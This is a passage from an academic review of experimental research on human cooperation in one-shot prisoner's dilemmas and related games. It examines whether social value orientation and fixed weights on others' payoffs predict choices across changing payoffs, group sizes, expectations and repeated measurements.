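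The two-person game in that experiment also fits poorly with Capraro's idea that payoffs alone roughly determine average cooperation. Its payoffs were 40, 30, 10 and 0 cents, double those of the 20-cent game. Doubling every payoff changes neither the threshold weight nor the prediction of the cooperative equilibrium. Yet 41 per cent cooperated, compared with 58 and 65 per cent in the 20-cent game, and all three groups came from Mechanical Turk. The gap is about as large as the payoff effects that Capraro set out to explain. Barcelo and Capraro excluded everyone who got a question about the rules wrong, which may explain part of it, since Horton and colleagues also found less cooperation among workers who had understood the payoffs.

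Wording can shift cooperation as well. In *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz compared instructions about giving with instructions about taking. The wording changed people's choices and beliefs in prisoner's dilemmas, but not their choices in dictator games. If it had altered how much people cared about a stranger's payoff, their choices in the dictator game should have changed too. It is more likely that the weight they put on that payoff stayed the same and their expectations of the other player changed. This explanation is consistent with fixed weights, but it implies that a weight alone is not enough to predict a choice when the other person also makes one.

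Some people do not seem to follow a weight at all. Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014), in *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, let players choose how much to cooperate. As the benefit-to-cost ratio rose, fewer people gave nothing and more gave everything, as fixed weights imply. But at every ratio a substantial group gave exactly half. Someone with a fixed weight should give everything or nothing unless their weight equals the threshold, so a habit of giving half describes this group better.

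None of these results shows whether people keep the same rank in cooperativeness from game to game, which is what a predictive typology needs most. If weights were fixed and players made no errors, nobody would cooperate in the ten-dollar game but defect in the 20-cent game, where the threshold is lower. Real players make errors, so some such reversals will happen anyway, and researchers should compare their frequency with how often people change their choice when they play an identical game twice with different strangers. If reversals were much more common than that, people's ranks would be changing with the payoffs, and neither a weight nor a label could predict their choices in both games. To test this, researchers have to observe the same people in several games.

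## Experiments that change the payoffs

If people put a fixed weight on a stranger's payoff, improving the payoffs for cooperating should lead some defectors to cooperate without causing any cooperators to defect. Several teams have varied the payoffs in one-shot dilemmas, and average cooperation usually changes in the direction the threshold rule implies. But the change tends to be smaller than it would be if everyone followed the rule exactly, and some players seem to follow a different rule.

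### Giving nothing, half or everything

In their experiment on rules of thumb, Capraro and colleagues gave 308 Mechanical Turk workers 10 cents each and let them transfer any part of it to a partner, who had the same choice. The experimenters multiplied each transfer by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10, so the multiplier was the benefit-to-cost ratio. Each person made one choice, under one multiplier. Anyone who answered a question about the payoffs wrongly could not take part.

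Overall, 52 per cent transferred everything, 22 per cent nothing, 19 per cent exactly half and 6 per cent some other amount. The regression coefficients imply roughly these shares at the lowest and highest multipliers, if the groups were the same size.

| Amount transferred | Multiplier of 2 | Multiplier of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29% | 13% |
| Half | 22% | 15% |
| Everything | 45% | 66% |

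The average transfer rose by about 1.9 cents between these multipliers, while the threshold weight fell from 0.5 to 0.1. If weights were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and everyone followed the threshold rule, the average would have risen by 4 cents. The actual rise may have been smaller because few people have weights between 0.1 and 0.5, or because some people pay little attention to the multiplier.

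The half-givers seem to belong to the second group. Their share did not change significantly, but there were only about 59 of them, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline.

A fixed weight on the other player's payoff cannot explain why some players gave half. If that weight is w and the multiplier is 3, giving a cent is worth 3w − 1 to the giver. Every cent given has the same value, so a player would give everything or nothing unless w were exactly 1/3. With a multiplier of 10, everyone who gave half would need a weight of exactly 0.1.

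A simple division into types predicts behavior no better. It implies that an individualist would keep all 10 cents and that a prosocial who wants the highest joint payoff would give them all away.

A prosocial who wants equality might give half, but only if they expect their partner to do the same. With a multiplier of 3, two players who each give 5 cents both end up with 20. If one gives 5 and the other nothing, the giver ends up with 5 cents and the partner with 25. This kind of prosocial should therefore give whatever they expect their partner to give, and it isn't obvious why so many people would expect exactly half.

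Capraro and colleagues suggest that half-givers rely on rules of thumb such as "half is fair", which suits a fixed sum but not a transfer that grows before it reaches the partner. When the experimenters asked for reasons, 24 per cent of the half-givers mentioned fairness, 15 per cent expected their partner to give half, 22 per cent were unsure what the partner would do, and 16 per cent described a compromise between generosity and self-interest. Each percentage represents about 9 to 14 people, and people don't always know why they acted as they did. Still, most of these reasons involve some concern for the partner or for what the partner will do. The half-givers may well value a stranger's money without calculating how much they should give as a result.

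Most prisoner's dilemmas let players only cooperate or defect, so people who would rather give half have to choose one or the other. Nobody knows which they choose, or whether they would make the same choice again.

### What one choice per person cannot show

Because each person faced only one multiplier, we can't tell from the experiment whether individuals have thresholds. If 45 per cent of people gave everything at a low multiplier and 66 per cent did at a high one, 21 per cent might have thresholds in between, while everyone else would do the same in both games. Alternatively, each person could have a 45 per cent chance of giving everything at the low multiplier and a 66 per cent chance at the high one. Capraro and colleagues describe both possibilities and acknowledge that their data fit either.

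If people have thresholds, a good measure of w should predict most choices. The link between orientation and cooperation shows that people differ in how likely they are to cooperate, but they could differ in this way without having sharp thresholds.

The obvious remedy is to have each person play several games, but Capraro and colleagues warn that people's earlier choices may then influence their later ones.

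### The same eight games in two designs

In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) used both designs. They recruited 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 Mechanical Turk workers to play eight prisoner's dilemmas each, without learning any results until the end. About a quarter of the workers dropped out. The researchers then had 1,609 other workers each play only one of the eight games.

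Mutual cooperation always paid 500 points. T was 600 or 800, P was 200 or 400, and S ranged from 20 to 180. In these games the threshold weight depends on what a player expects. Cooperating with a cooperator costs T − R and gives the partner R − S. Cooperating with a defector costs P − S and gives the partner T − P. For a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to do either,

threshold weight = (T − R + P − S) / (R − S + T − P) = (1 − K) / (1 + K)

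where K is the K index, (R − P) / (T − S). Grinberg and Hristova credit Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah with introducing this index in 1965, and Rapoport (1967), in *A note on the "index of cooperation" for Prisoner's Dilemma*, returned to it two years later. Its link to the threshold explains why it should predict average cooperation. A higher K means that an undecided player needs to care less about the partner in order to cooperate.

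The next table compares matching games from the eight. The predicted changes assume that weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that every player thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. All figures are average changes in the cooperation rate, in percentage points.

| Change in payoffs | Predicted by fixed weights | Students, eight games | Workers, eight games | Workers, one game |
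|---|---|---|---|---|
| P rises from 200 to 400, and S doubles | −34 | −10 | −5 | −8 |
| T rises from 600 to 800 | −11 | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| S falls from 90 to 20, or from 180 to 40 | −6 | −2 | −3 | −1 |

Raising P, which reduces what the pair gains by cooperating, lowered cooperation in all three groups, but by much less than the calculation implies. Gächter and colleagues attribute between 15 and 37 per cent of the effect to changes in what players expected of each other.

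Lowering S had almost no effect. Gächter and colleagues suggest that the loss from cooperating with a defector matters only to players who expect defection, and most of them want to defect anyway. The threshold rule offers another explanation. A lower S increases a player's loss from cooperating with a defector, but it also increases the harm that defecting does to a cooperator. These effects partly cancel for a player who is unsure what the partner will do.

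The result for T is harder to reconcile with fixed weights. A higher temptation reduced cooperation by 9 to 11 points among people who played all eight games, and not at all among those who played one. With fixed weights, a person's threshold in a game should not depend on which other games they have seen. Gächter and colleagues think the contrast between games drew attention to the temptation. They also considered that players might have changed their choices because they thought the experimenter expected it. In either case, people who play several games may respond to payoffs they would otherwise ignore, so an experiment that measures individual thresholds may also alter them.

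### Who switched, and in which direction

Among the people who played all eight games, 67 per cent of the students and 70 per cent of the workers cooperated in some and defected in others. A quarter of the students always defected and 8 per cent always cooperated, compared with 17 and 13 per cent of the workers. A type defined as a fixed behaviour would therefore describe at most a third of these people.

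Raising P in these games raises the threshold for cooperating, whatever a player expects the partner to do. Someone with a fixed weight and steady expectations may therefore switch from cooperating to defecting when P rises from 200 to 400 in matching games, but should never switch the other way. Yet 30 per cent of the students and 36 per cent of the workers defected at 200 and cooperated at 400 in at least one of four comparisons. They made up nearly half of the students who switched and about half of the workers who switched.

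If people tossed a coin in every game, about 68 per cent would break the expected order at least once in four comparisons. The share among people who switched was lower, but not by much. Some may have changed their expectations from game to game, and others may have been inconsistent. Because nobody played the same game twice, we can't tell how many of the violations were noise.

Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, removed the uncertainty about the partner by using prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player can respond to the first player's choice. A second mover who faces a cooperator has a threshold of (T − R) / (R − S). Each person again played eight games with different payoffs. Few second movers used the strategy of cooperating only with cooperators in every game, and most changed strategy between games. They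 used this strategy less often when they gained more by defecting on a cooperator and when the cooperator lost less. Both changes raise the threshold, so both effects are in the direction that fixed weights imply.

### Does risk or temptation matter more?

A 2018 meta-analysis by Friederike Mengel seems to contradict the finding that S hardly matters. She compared average cooperation across 73 games played once or with randomly changing partners. As Gächter and colleagues report, she measured risk as (P − S) / P, the share of the mutual-defection payoff that a player loses by cooperating with a defector. Cooperation fell by about 2.6 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in risk. Temptation, measured as (T − R) / T, had no effect once she controlled for risk and the gain from mutual cooperation.

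Gächter and colleagues re-analysed her data and found that the result depended on which games they included. Seven of the 73 games were not prisoner's dilemmas in the strict sense of T > R > P > S. In 30 others, T + S was at least 2R, so a pair earned at least as much in total when one player exploited the other as when both cooperated. In the remaining 36 games, the estimated effect of risk shrank to 0.5 points and was not statistically significant.

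In the 30 games where exploitation paid the pair at least as much as mutual cooperation, the estimate was 1.8 points, which was also not significant. Gächter and colleagues speculate that people may be more willing to be exploited when this raises the total. The threshold rule leads to a similar idea. When T + S is greater than 2R, the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator is above 1, so even someone who maximises the joint payoff should defect on a cooperator. Players then have a reason to cooperate mainly if they expect defection, in which case cooperating costs them P − S. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also differed in their instructions and in how they presented the task.

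The effect of the gain from mutual cooperation is more robust, remaining positive in every version of the re-analysis. In earlier work that Gächter and colleagues review, Charness and colleagues found that cooperation increased with R, and Engel and Zhurakhovska found that it decreased as P rose across 11 one-shot games. The threshold rule implies both results. Gächter and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment in which 62 people played 15 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 37 to 77 per cent, and only the gain from mutual cooperation, out of the three incentives, had a clear effect.

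### Larger groups

Group size also changes the incentives, in a way that depends on the game. One long-standing view is that large groups fail because each member gains less from cooperation relative to its cost. Others reply that the benefit may grow with the group. Barcelo and Capraro chose one game to match each view. In their public goods games, each contribution was worth more in total when there were more players, while in their prisoner's dilemmas a fixed benefit was split among more people. Earlier one-shot studies of the prisoner's dilemma had changed the cost or the benefit along with the group size, which made their results hard to interpret.

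People contributed more in the larger public goods game, as the threshold rule implies, but cooperated less in the larger prisoner's dilemma, which the rule does not explain (see the previous section). The evidence for the increase is strong (p = 0.0002), but the decrease is less certain.

Barcelo and Capraro show that two standard models each explain half of this pattern. If people put a fixed weight on the group's total payoff relative to their own, cooperation should rise with group size in the public goods game and stay the same in the prisoner's dilemma. If they dislike unequal payoffs, as in Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model, cooperation should fall in the prisoner's dilemma and stay the same in the public goods game. Both motives are common among people classified as prosocial, so a larger group might affect one prosocial person differently from another. Barcelo and Capraro did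 not measure orientation, so their data can't show whether it did.

They also cite an experiment with repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which pairs cooperated more than groups of three, while groups of three, four and five cooperated about equally. This suggests that having a single partner has a special effect, rather than that concern for others weakens gradually as groups grow. But in a repeated game, people in pairs can retaliate against only the person who defected, which people in larger groups often cannot do, so the result may not carry over to one-shot games.

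### Does orientation predict better when the conflict is sharper?

Payoffs could also affect how well orientation predicts cooperation. Thielmann and colleagues tested this by comparing prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with low and high values of the K index. The table gives the average correlation between cooperation and each of four traits, including Machiavellianism, a questionnaire measure of how manipulative and cynical a person is.

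| Trait | Sharp conflict (K below 0.4) | Mild conflict (K of 0.4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Social value orientation | 0.33 (69 samples) | 0.26 (40 samples) |
| Honesty-humility | 0.19 (10 samples) | 0.15 (14 samples) |
| Competitiveness | −0.05 (7 samples) | −0.17 (23 samples) |
| Machiavellianism | −0.10 (10 samples) | −0.22 (4 samples) |

Orientation predicted cooperation somewhat better when the conflict was stronger. The trend was only just significant in a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. It was also small compared with how much the correlations varied between studies.

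The threshold rule implies that orientation's predictive power peaks at a middle value of K instead of rising or falling steadily. The two types should differ most when the threshold is close to the cutoff between them (0.41 on the Slider Measure), which happens when K is about 0.42 for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Splitting games at K = 0.4 puts games near the peak into both groups, so it would tend to hide this pattern. A better test would compare games with low, middle and high values of K.

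Competitiveness and Machiavellianism both predicted defection better when the conflict was mild, so personality does not always matter most when the conflict is sharp. The threshold rule can explain this. When people give up little by cooperating, even those who care only a little about others should cooperate, and those who still defect are mostly indifferent or hostile. When they would have to give up a lot, many people of ordinary goodwill defect too, so defection is weaker evidence of hostility. These comparisons include very few samples, particularly the four for Machiavellianism.

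The K index can also conceal differences between games that matter for prediction. Moisan, Ten Brincke and colleagues (2018), in *Not all Prisoner's Dilemma games are equal*, measured people's social preferences and had them play a range of prisoner's dilemmas. In some games, cooperation did not depend on those preferences. In others, generous players could be exploited, and in a third set, generosity consistently benefited them.

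Two games with a K of 0.5 show how this could happen. In the 20-cent game from the previous section, the threshold is 0.33 whatever a player expects their partner to do. With payoffs of 20, 19, 9 and 0 cents, the threshold is 0.05 for a player who expects cooperation and 0.82 for one who expects defection. In this second game, nearly everyone who trusts their partner should cooperate and nearly everyone who doesn't should defect, whether they are prosocial or mildly proself. Orientation would then add little to a prediction based on trust. However, Moisan and colleagues studied repeated choices, where players can also respond to others' past behavior, so their map of games may look different for a single encounter.

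### Making cooperation pay

If payoffs can make orientation irrelevant, rewarding cooperation should be able to raise proselfs' cooperation to the level of prosocials'. Pedrazzini, Gurtner and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, conclude from earlier research that proselfs cooperate about as much as prosocials when there are economic incentives to do so, citing a study by Emonds and colleagues and the 2009 meta-analysis by Balliet and colleagues.

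The meta-analysis only weakly supports this conclusion. The gap between the types was smaller when participants were paid, but it did not disappear, and the larger 2020 meta-analysis found no effect of payment across all games. Real money also makes defection more profitable, so it does not specifically reward cooperation.

Rewarding cooperation itself should still narrow the gap. Suppose an experimenter pays a bonus of 4 cents to anyone who cooperates in the 20-cent game. The net cost of cooperating falls from 5 cents to 1, and the threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.07. If weights were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and everyone followed the rule, the share of proselfs who cooperate would rise from 19 to 84 per cent, while all the prosocials would cooperate with or without the bonus. The two types would behave almost alike, although nobody's orientation had changed.

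With a bonus above 5 cents, even a pure individualist should cooperate, but the game is then no longer a dilemma. Cooperating leaves a competitor 20 cents further behind the other player, or less far ahead, than defecting does, so a competitor would need a bonus of more than 20 cents to cooperate. An incentive that works on most proselfs could therefore fail with this small group.

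## Studies of the same people in several games

Researchers can test more directly whether people have lasting types by having the same people play several games, since average cooperation rates can't show this. If types matter, people who cooperate in one game should be more likely than others to cooperate in the next, even if the overall cooperation rate is much higher or lower in the second game.

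The real test in this design is whether people keep their rank in cooperativeness from game to game, apart from chance errors. Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016) recommend the design in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, but they write that the idea that social values drive choices would be in doubt if a person's behaviour depended on the incentives. That is the wrong test, because people with fixed weights respond to incentives too.

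### Do the same people cooperate in different games?

In 2014 Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand reported that people's choices in different cooperation games were strongly related. They called this general and lasting willingness to give something up to benefit others a "cooperative phenotype". *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* reports similar stability across settings and over time among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States.

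Playing several games in one sitting can make people look more consistent than they are. Yamagishi, Mifune and colleagues (2013), in *Is behavioral pro-sociality game-specific?*, reduced this problem by leaving several months between games. Their participants played two prisoner's dilemmas, a dictator game, a "faith game" and a trust game, in which one player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other player decides how much to return. Behaviour was still strongly consistent and was related to social value orientation. But participants' expectations of others were also consistent with their own choices from game to game, so a steady view of other people may explain some of the consistency in behaviour.

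*Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* put people in ten situations and found that those who were more generous also tended to be more trusting and trustworthy, but did not tend to be more willing to punish uncooperative people.

Other researchers have found much weaker links between games. Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2015), in *Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, had 219 Belgian psychology students complete the Slider Measure and then play seven kinds of one-shot game for real money. The average correlation between pairs of games was 0.22, and 7 of the 21 correlations were not statistically significant. If half the players cooperated in each of two games, a correlation of 0.22 would mean that 61 per cent made the same choice in both, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

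The games formed two loose groups. One contained the public goods game, the commons dilemma, the trust game and the assurance game (like the prisoner's dilemma, except that mutual cooperation pays more than exploiting a cooperator), and the other contained the dictator and ultimatum games. The prisoner's dilemma was equally related to both groups, perhaps because players have to consider both what the other player will do and how much to give up for them.

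Orientation had an average correlation of only 0.16 with the seven games and explained very little of the consistency between them. If orientation were the only thing linking two games, they would correlate with each other at 0.16 × 0.16, or about 0.03. Correcting for error in the Slider, using its two-year retest correlation of 0.64, raises this only to 0.04. The actual correlation was 0.22, so most of the consistency came from something the Slider didn't measure. This could have been the students' expectations, their understanding of the payoffs or a wish to look generous. The sample may have hidden part of orientation's influence, though, because 73 per cent of the students were prosocial and they differed less than a broader group would.

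The students also played ten rounds of a giving game against two programmed partners. One partner began by giving nothing and the other by giving everything, and both then copied what the student had done. Prosocials and proselfs both gave little to the partner who began by giving nothing. Prosocials returned more than proselfs to the generous partner, but the gap between the two groups was only just significantly larger than it was with the other partner.

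In 2011, Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann used a formal model to estimate how much each person disliked having less than others and having more, and tested whether these estimates predicted the same person's choices in other games. Aversion to inequality predicted the behaviour of the group better than that of individuals. This can happen because a model can predict the right number of cooperators without correctly identifying who they are. If a model predicts that 40 particular people out of 100 will cooperate, and 40 people do, its prediction for the group is perfect. But if its predictions for individuals were no better than chance, only about 16 of those 40 particular people would have cooperated.

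The links may be weak because different games draw on different traits. Popov and Thielmann (2024), in *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, tested this idea with 2,479 people and six games. People who generally believed that others were prosocial behaved more prosocially in both games where their payoff depended on a stranger's unknown choice. Unconditional concern for others predicted behaviour in only one of the two games where people could exploit someone. Support for the theory was therefore mixed, but the results make it less surprising that a person can be generous in one game and cautious in another.

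### One game with different payoffs

Capraro's objection concerns payoffs, so the most relevant evidence comes from people who play the same kind of game with different payoffs. In *Behavioral Consistency within the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and colleagues recruited 209 students, excluded 19 who had not understood the rules, and had the rest play 16 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas without feedback. The games differed in their stakes (high or low), the two players' payoffs (equal or unequal) and the K index (0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2). The students played one of the games twice. The table combines the results with those from the study of seven games.

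| The two choices being compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two dictator games | 0.70 |
| The same prisoner's dilemma, played twice | 0.45 |
| Two prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs (average) | 0.36 |
| Two different kinds of game (average) | 0.22 |

Changing the payoffs lowered the correlation between people's choices from 0.45 to 0.36, so most of the inconsistency was present even when nothing changed between choices. If the payoffs had changed who cooperated more than whom, the correlation should have dropped much further. The 0.45 comes from one pair of choices, and its true value could be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.56, so changing the payoffs may not have affected consistency at all.

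Even fixed weights would produce correlations well below 1 between games with different payoffs. The cooperation rates in a later experiment show why. In *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?* (Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2020), 178 students each played eight prisoner's dilemmas, two at each level of K. The predictions below assume, as before, that weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that players think their partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

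| K index | Threshold weight | Predicted cooperation | Observed cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 89% | 76% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 75% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 57% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 33% | 50% |

Cooperation rates ranged from 48 per cent in the harshest game to 77 per cent in the mildest. Even if choices followed the expected order, with everyone who cooperated in the harshest game also cooperating in the mildest, 29 per cent of people would have cooperated only in the mildest, and the correlation between the two games would be only 0.53. A modest correlation is therefore weak evidence against fixed weights when the payoffs are very different.

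Individual choices can still contradict each other. Mullett, McDonald and Brown (2019), in *Cooperation in public goods games*, gave people a public goods game and a two-option dilemma with matching incentives. Participants moved second in both, so they didn't have to guess what others would do. Their average cooperation in one task helped predict their average cooperation in the other, but 28 per cent of responses were clear reversals of preference. Simply repeating a game could produce a similar rate. If choices in two plays of an identical prisoner's dilemma had a correlation of 0.45 and half of them were cooperative, about 27.5 per cent of people would change their choice. The tasks and participants were different, so the comparison is rough, but reversals at this rate don't necessarily mean that preferences are unstable. Mullett and colleagues conclude that prosociality is a trait of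 individuals, much like risk aversion.

### Predicting an average instead of a choice

If single choices are partly noise, averaging many of them should reveal each person's stable tendency. For example, a prosocial person might cooperate with a probability of 65 per cent in every game and a proself person with a probability of 35 per cent. In a single game, the prosocial person would cooperate while the proself person defected only 42 per cent of the time, and they would make the same choice nearly half the time. Over 16 games, the prosocial person would have about a 94 per cent chance of cooperating more often than the proself person, but the best prediction of either person's choice in any one game would still be wrong 35 per cent of the time.

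People of the same type also differ from each other, so the real gain is smaller. If each choice correlates equally well with orientation, and r is the average correlation between one choice and another, then for the average of k choices:

correlation with the average = correlation with one choice × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

If the correlation between orientation and a single choice in the prisoner's dilemma is 0.32, the pooled estimate, and r is 0.36, as in the 16 games, then orientation's correlation with a person's average cooperation would be 0.44 over four games and 0.51 over 16. It could not exceed 0.53 however many games people played. Over 16 games, orientation would account for about a quarter of the variation in people's average cooperation, compared with a tenth of the variation in a single choice.

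The 2020 experiment applied the same principle to behaviour outside the laboratory. The students played eight versions each of the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the commons dilemma. They also answered 12 sets of questions about everyday prosocial behaviour, such as giving blood, donating to charity and saving energy. These are the average correlations between the two kinds of measure:

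| Measure | One game, one behaviour | Eight games, one behaviour | Eight games, all behaviours combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Public goods game | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Commons dilemma | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Averaging over games helped most in the prisoner's dilemma, where each choice is yes or no. In the public goods game, people chose an amount and tended to choose similar amounts each time, so seven more games added little. Averaging also can't produce a strong relation where there is almost none, as in the commons dilemma. The Slider Measure, which is itself an average of six choices, correlated 0.20 with single behaviours and 0.35 with all of them combined, at least as good as eight rounds of any game. However, Haesevoets and colleagues relied on students' self-reports rather than observed behaviour.

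Averaging removes only errors that vary from one choice to the next, so a misunderstanding that lasts through all 16 games still affects the score. An average also hides how someone responds to payoffs. A student who cooperates in only the eight mildest games can have the same score as one who tosses a coin 16 times, although we could predict only the first student's choices.

### Types based on responses to payoffs

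Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues looked for types in the way people respond to different payoffs. They recruited 541 people at a fair in Barcelona, each of whom played between 13 and 18 rounds with changing partners. R was always 10 and P was always 5, but T varied from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10, which produced four kinds of game:

- in the prisoner's dilemma (T > R and P > S), defecting always pays more, and 29 per cent of choices were cooperative;
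- in the snowdrift game (T > R and S > P), it pays to do the opposite of the partner, and 40 per cent were cooperative;
- in the stag hunt (R > T and P > S), it pays to do the same as the partner, and 46 per cent were cooperative;
- in the harmony game (R > T and S > P), cooperating always pays more, and 80 per cent were cooperative.

The researchers calculated how often each person cooperated in each kind of game and used a clustering algorithm to group people with similar results. It produced five groups. The last column below, which is not from their paper, gives a weight w, and where necessary an expectation, that would lead to the same rule.

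| Group | Share | When they cooperate | Matching weight and expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | When S is at least T | w = −1, whatever they expect |
| Pessimists | 21% | When S > P | w = 0, expecting defection |
| Optimists | 20% | When R > T | w = 0, expecting cooperation |
| Trustful | 17% | Almost always | High positive w |
| Undefined | 12% | About half the time | None |

The envious group matches competitors exactly, apart from ties. A competitor who cooperates with a defector gets S while the partner gets T, and one who defects on a cooperator gets T while the partner gets S. If both make the same choice, they get the same payoff. Cooperating therefore improves the competitor's standing relative to the partner only if S is greater than T, whatever the partner does.

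Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues also link the envious group to competitors and the trustful group to altruists. They suggest that optimists could be cooperative types and find no clear counterpart for pessimists. But both groups could instead be individualists who differ in what they expect of others, because a purely selfish person would behave like an optimist if they always expected cooperation and like a pessimist if they always expected defection.

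In the prisoner's dilemma, the envious, the pessimists and the optimists all defect. They make up 71 per cent of the sample, and "proself" is a reasonable name for them in that game. But the label is a poor predictor of behaviour in the stag hunt, where the optimists cooperate and the other two groups don't.

The share of envious people is surprisingly high, since allocation tasks usually classify about one person in ten as a competitor. The prizes may have encouraged rivalry, because players earned tickets in a lottery for four shopping vouchers, and a partner's tickets slightly reduced everyone else's chance of winning. Players also saw feedback after each round, so some may have become less cooperative after meeting defectors.

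It is less certain that the groups are separate. Each person made only about three choices in each kind of game, so their cooperation rates were measured imprecisely. The algorithm found no clear groups when the researchers shuffled choices between people, but that comparison shows only that individuals were consistent. Individuals would also be consistent if weights and expectations varied smoothly across the population, and the algorithm could still divide them into five groups.

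*The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2019) instead sorts people into three types by the weights that best explain their choices. The strongly altruistic type resembles the traditional prosocial. The moderately altruistic type fits the traditional categories less well, because someone with a small positive weight can be an individualist on the Slider but cooperate in a mild dilemma. No single weight describes the third type, who resent earning less than others. People of all three types would choose differently under different payoffs, as the people in Barcelona did.

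### Helping in a simulated emergency

Situations can differ in more than their payoffs. *Patterns of cooperation during collective emergencies in the help-or-escape social dilemma* (Moussaïd and Trauernicht, 2016) compared how 104 people in Berlin helped strangers in a calm situation and in a simulated emergency. Each participant's chance of success fell steadily from 100 per cent until they pressed a button to leave. Before leaving, they could help up to eight others, which raised each one's chance from 10 to 60 per cent and lowered the helper's own chance by 10 percentage points.

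In the calm version, participants imagined catching a train. They had 60 seconds and could win 1 euro. In the emergency, they imagined escaping from a station after an explosion, with 15 seconds to get out and 4 euros to lose. Everyone played five calm rounds first and the emergency rounds last, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

On average, participants gave up about 43 per cent of their chance of success in both versions. But 52 per cent of the individualists took less risk for others in the emergency, while 44 per cent of the prosocials took more. Moussaïd and Trauernicht conclude that emergencies amplify people's existing tendencies.

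The evidence for amplification is weaker than it looks, partly because 44 per cent of prosocials is not a majority. The statistical tests also used a measure of change that favours amplification. The researchers divided each rise by the largest rise possible for that person, and each fall by the largest fall possible. For someone who began by giving up 80 per cent of their chance, a rise of 10 points counts as a half and a fall of 10 points as only an eighth. For someone who began at 20 per cent, the reverse is true. Random changes would therefore make generous people seem to become more generous and selfish people more selfish.

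Prosocials helped 4.3 people on average in the calm version and 3.7 in the emergency, while individualists helped 2.0 and 1.4. Both groups helped fewer people in the emergency because each moment of hesitation took away more of their chance to help when time was short, but the gap between them hardly changed. These averages imply a correlation between type and helping of about 0.5 in both versions, well above the usual 0.3 for a single choice in a dilemma. The correlation was probably higher partly because helping was averaged over five rounds, and partly because the people in need could not act, so helpers had no reason to wonder what they would do.

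## Studies of expectations and decision time

In a prisoner's dilemma, unlike in the simulated emergency, the other person can act too, so most players form an expectation of what that person will do. Two people who put the same weight on a stranger's payoff may choose differently because one expects more cooperation from strangers. Researchers have studied how expectations relate to orientation and which better predicts a person's choice. Others have timed choices to find out whether some people decide to cooperate faster than others.

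### Three accounts of expectations

In their goal-expectation hypothesis, Pruitt and Kimmel proposed in 1977 that people cooperate only if they want mutual cooperation and expect the other person to cooperate. Pletzer and colleagues reason that prosocials, who already have this goal, should cooperate when they expect cooperation, while proselfs, who lack it, should defect whatever they expect. Consistent with this, Boone and colleagues found in 2010 that expecting cooperation made prosocials, but not proselfs, more cooperative.

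Expectations may also depend on orientation. Kelley and Stahelski argued in 1970 that people base their expectations of others on how others have treated them. Competitive people provoke even cooperative people into competing, so they rarely see cooperation and should expect everyone to compete. Cooperative people meet both kinds and should expect others to vary. This is called the triangle hypothesis because a chart of people's own types against the types they expect would form a triangle.

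In a simpler account, called assumed similarity, people who know nothing about a stranger use themselves as a guide, so prosocials expect others to be prosocial and competitors expect others to be competitive. In a variant called the cone model, individualists expect similarity most strongly, because selfishness is also the popular stereotype of other people.

Both the triangle hypothesis and assumed similarity imply that prosocials expect more cooperation than proselfs do, so this difference alone does not show which is right. Individualists and competitors both tend to defect in a social dilemma, so a player who expects to meet either type will expect defection. Aksoy and Weesie learned more in 2012 by measuring how much people's expectations varied as well as their average. Individualists' expectations varied least, as the cone model implies.

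### How strongly expectations predict cooperation

Pletzer and colleagues pooled 33 studies, with 4,793 people, that measured both orientation and expectations. Prosocials expected more cooperation than proselfs by about 0.4 standard deviations. A randomly chosen prosocial would expect more cooperation than a randomly chosen proself about 61 per cent of the time. Individualists and competitors did not differ in their expectations. A trim-and-fill correction for missing studies reduced the gap between prosocials and proselfs to 0.3 standard deviations, although unpublished studies showed as large a gap as published ones.

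They then combined three average correlations.

| Correlation between | Studies | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and expectation | 32 | 4,689 | 0.21 |
| Orientation and cooperation | 39 | 5,521 | 0.32 |
| Expectation and cooperation | 34 | 4,932 | 0.63 |

If a prosocial orientation makes people expect more cooperation from others, and that expectation makes them cooperate, then expectations account for part of the 0.32 link between orientation and cooperation. That part is 0.12, the product of the link between orientation and expectation (0.21) and the link between expectation and cooperation among people with the same orientation (0.59). The remaining 0.20 is the link between orientation and cooperation among people with the same expectations.

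Expectation predicts cooperation much better than orientation does. Alone, expectation accounts for about 39 per cent of the variation in cooperation and orientation for 10 per cent. Together they account for 43 per cent, so knowing a player's orientation adds only a little once we know what the player expects.

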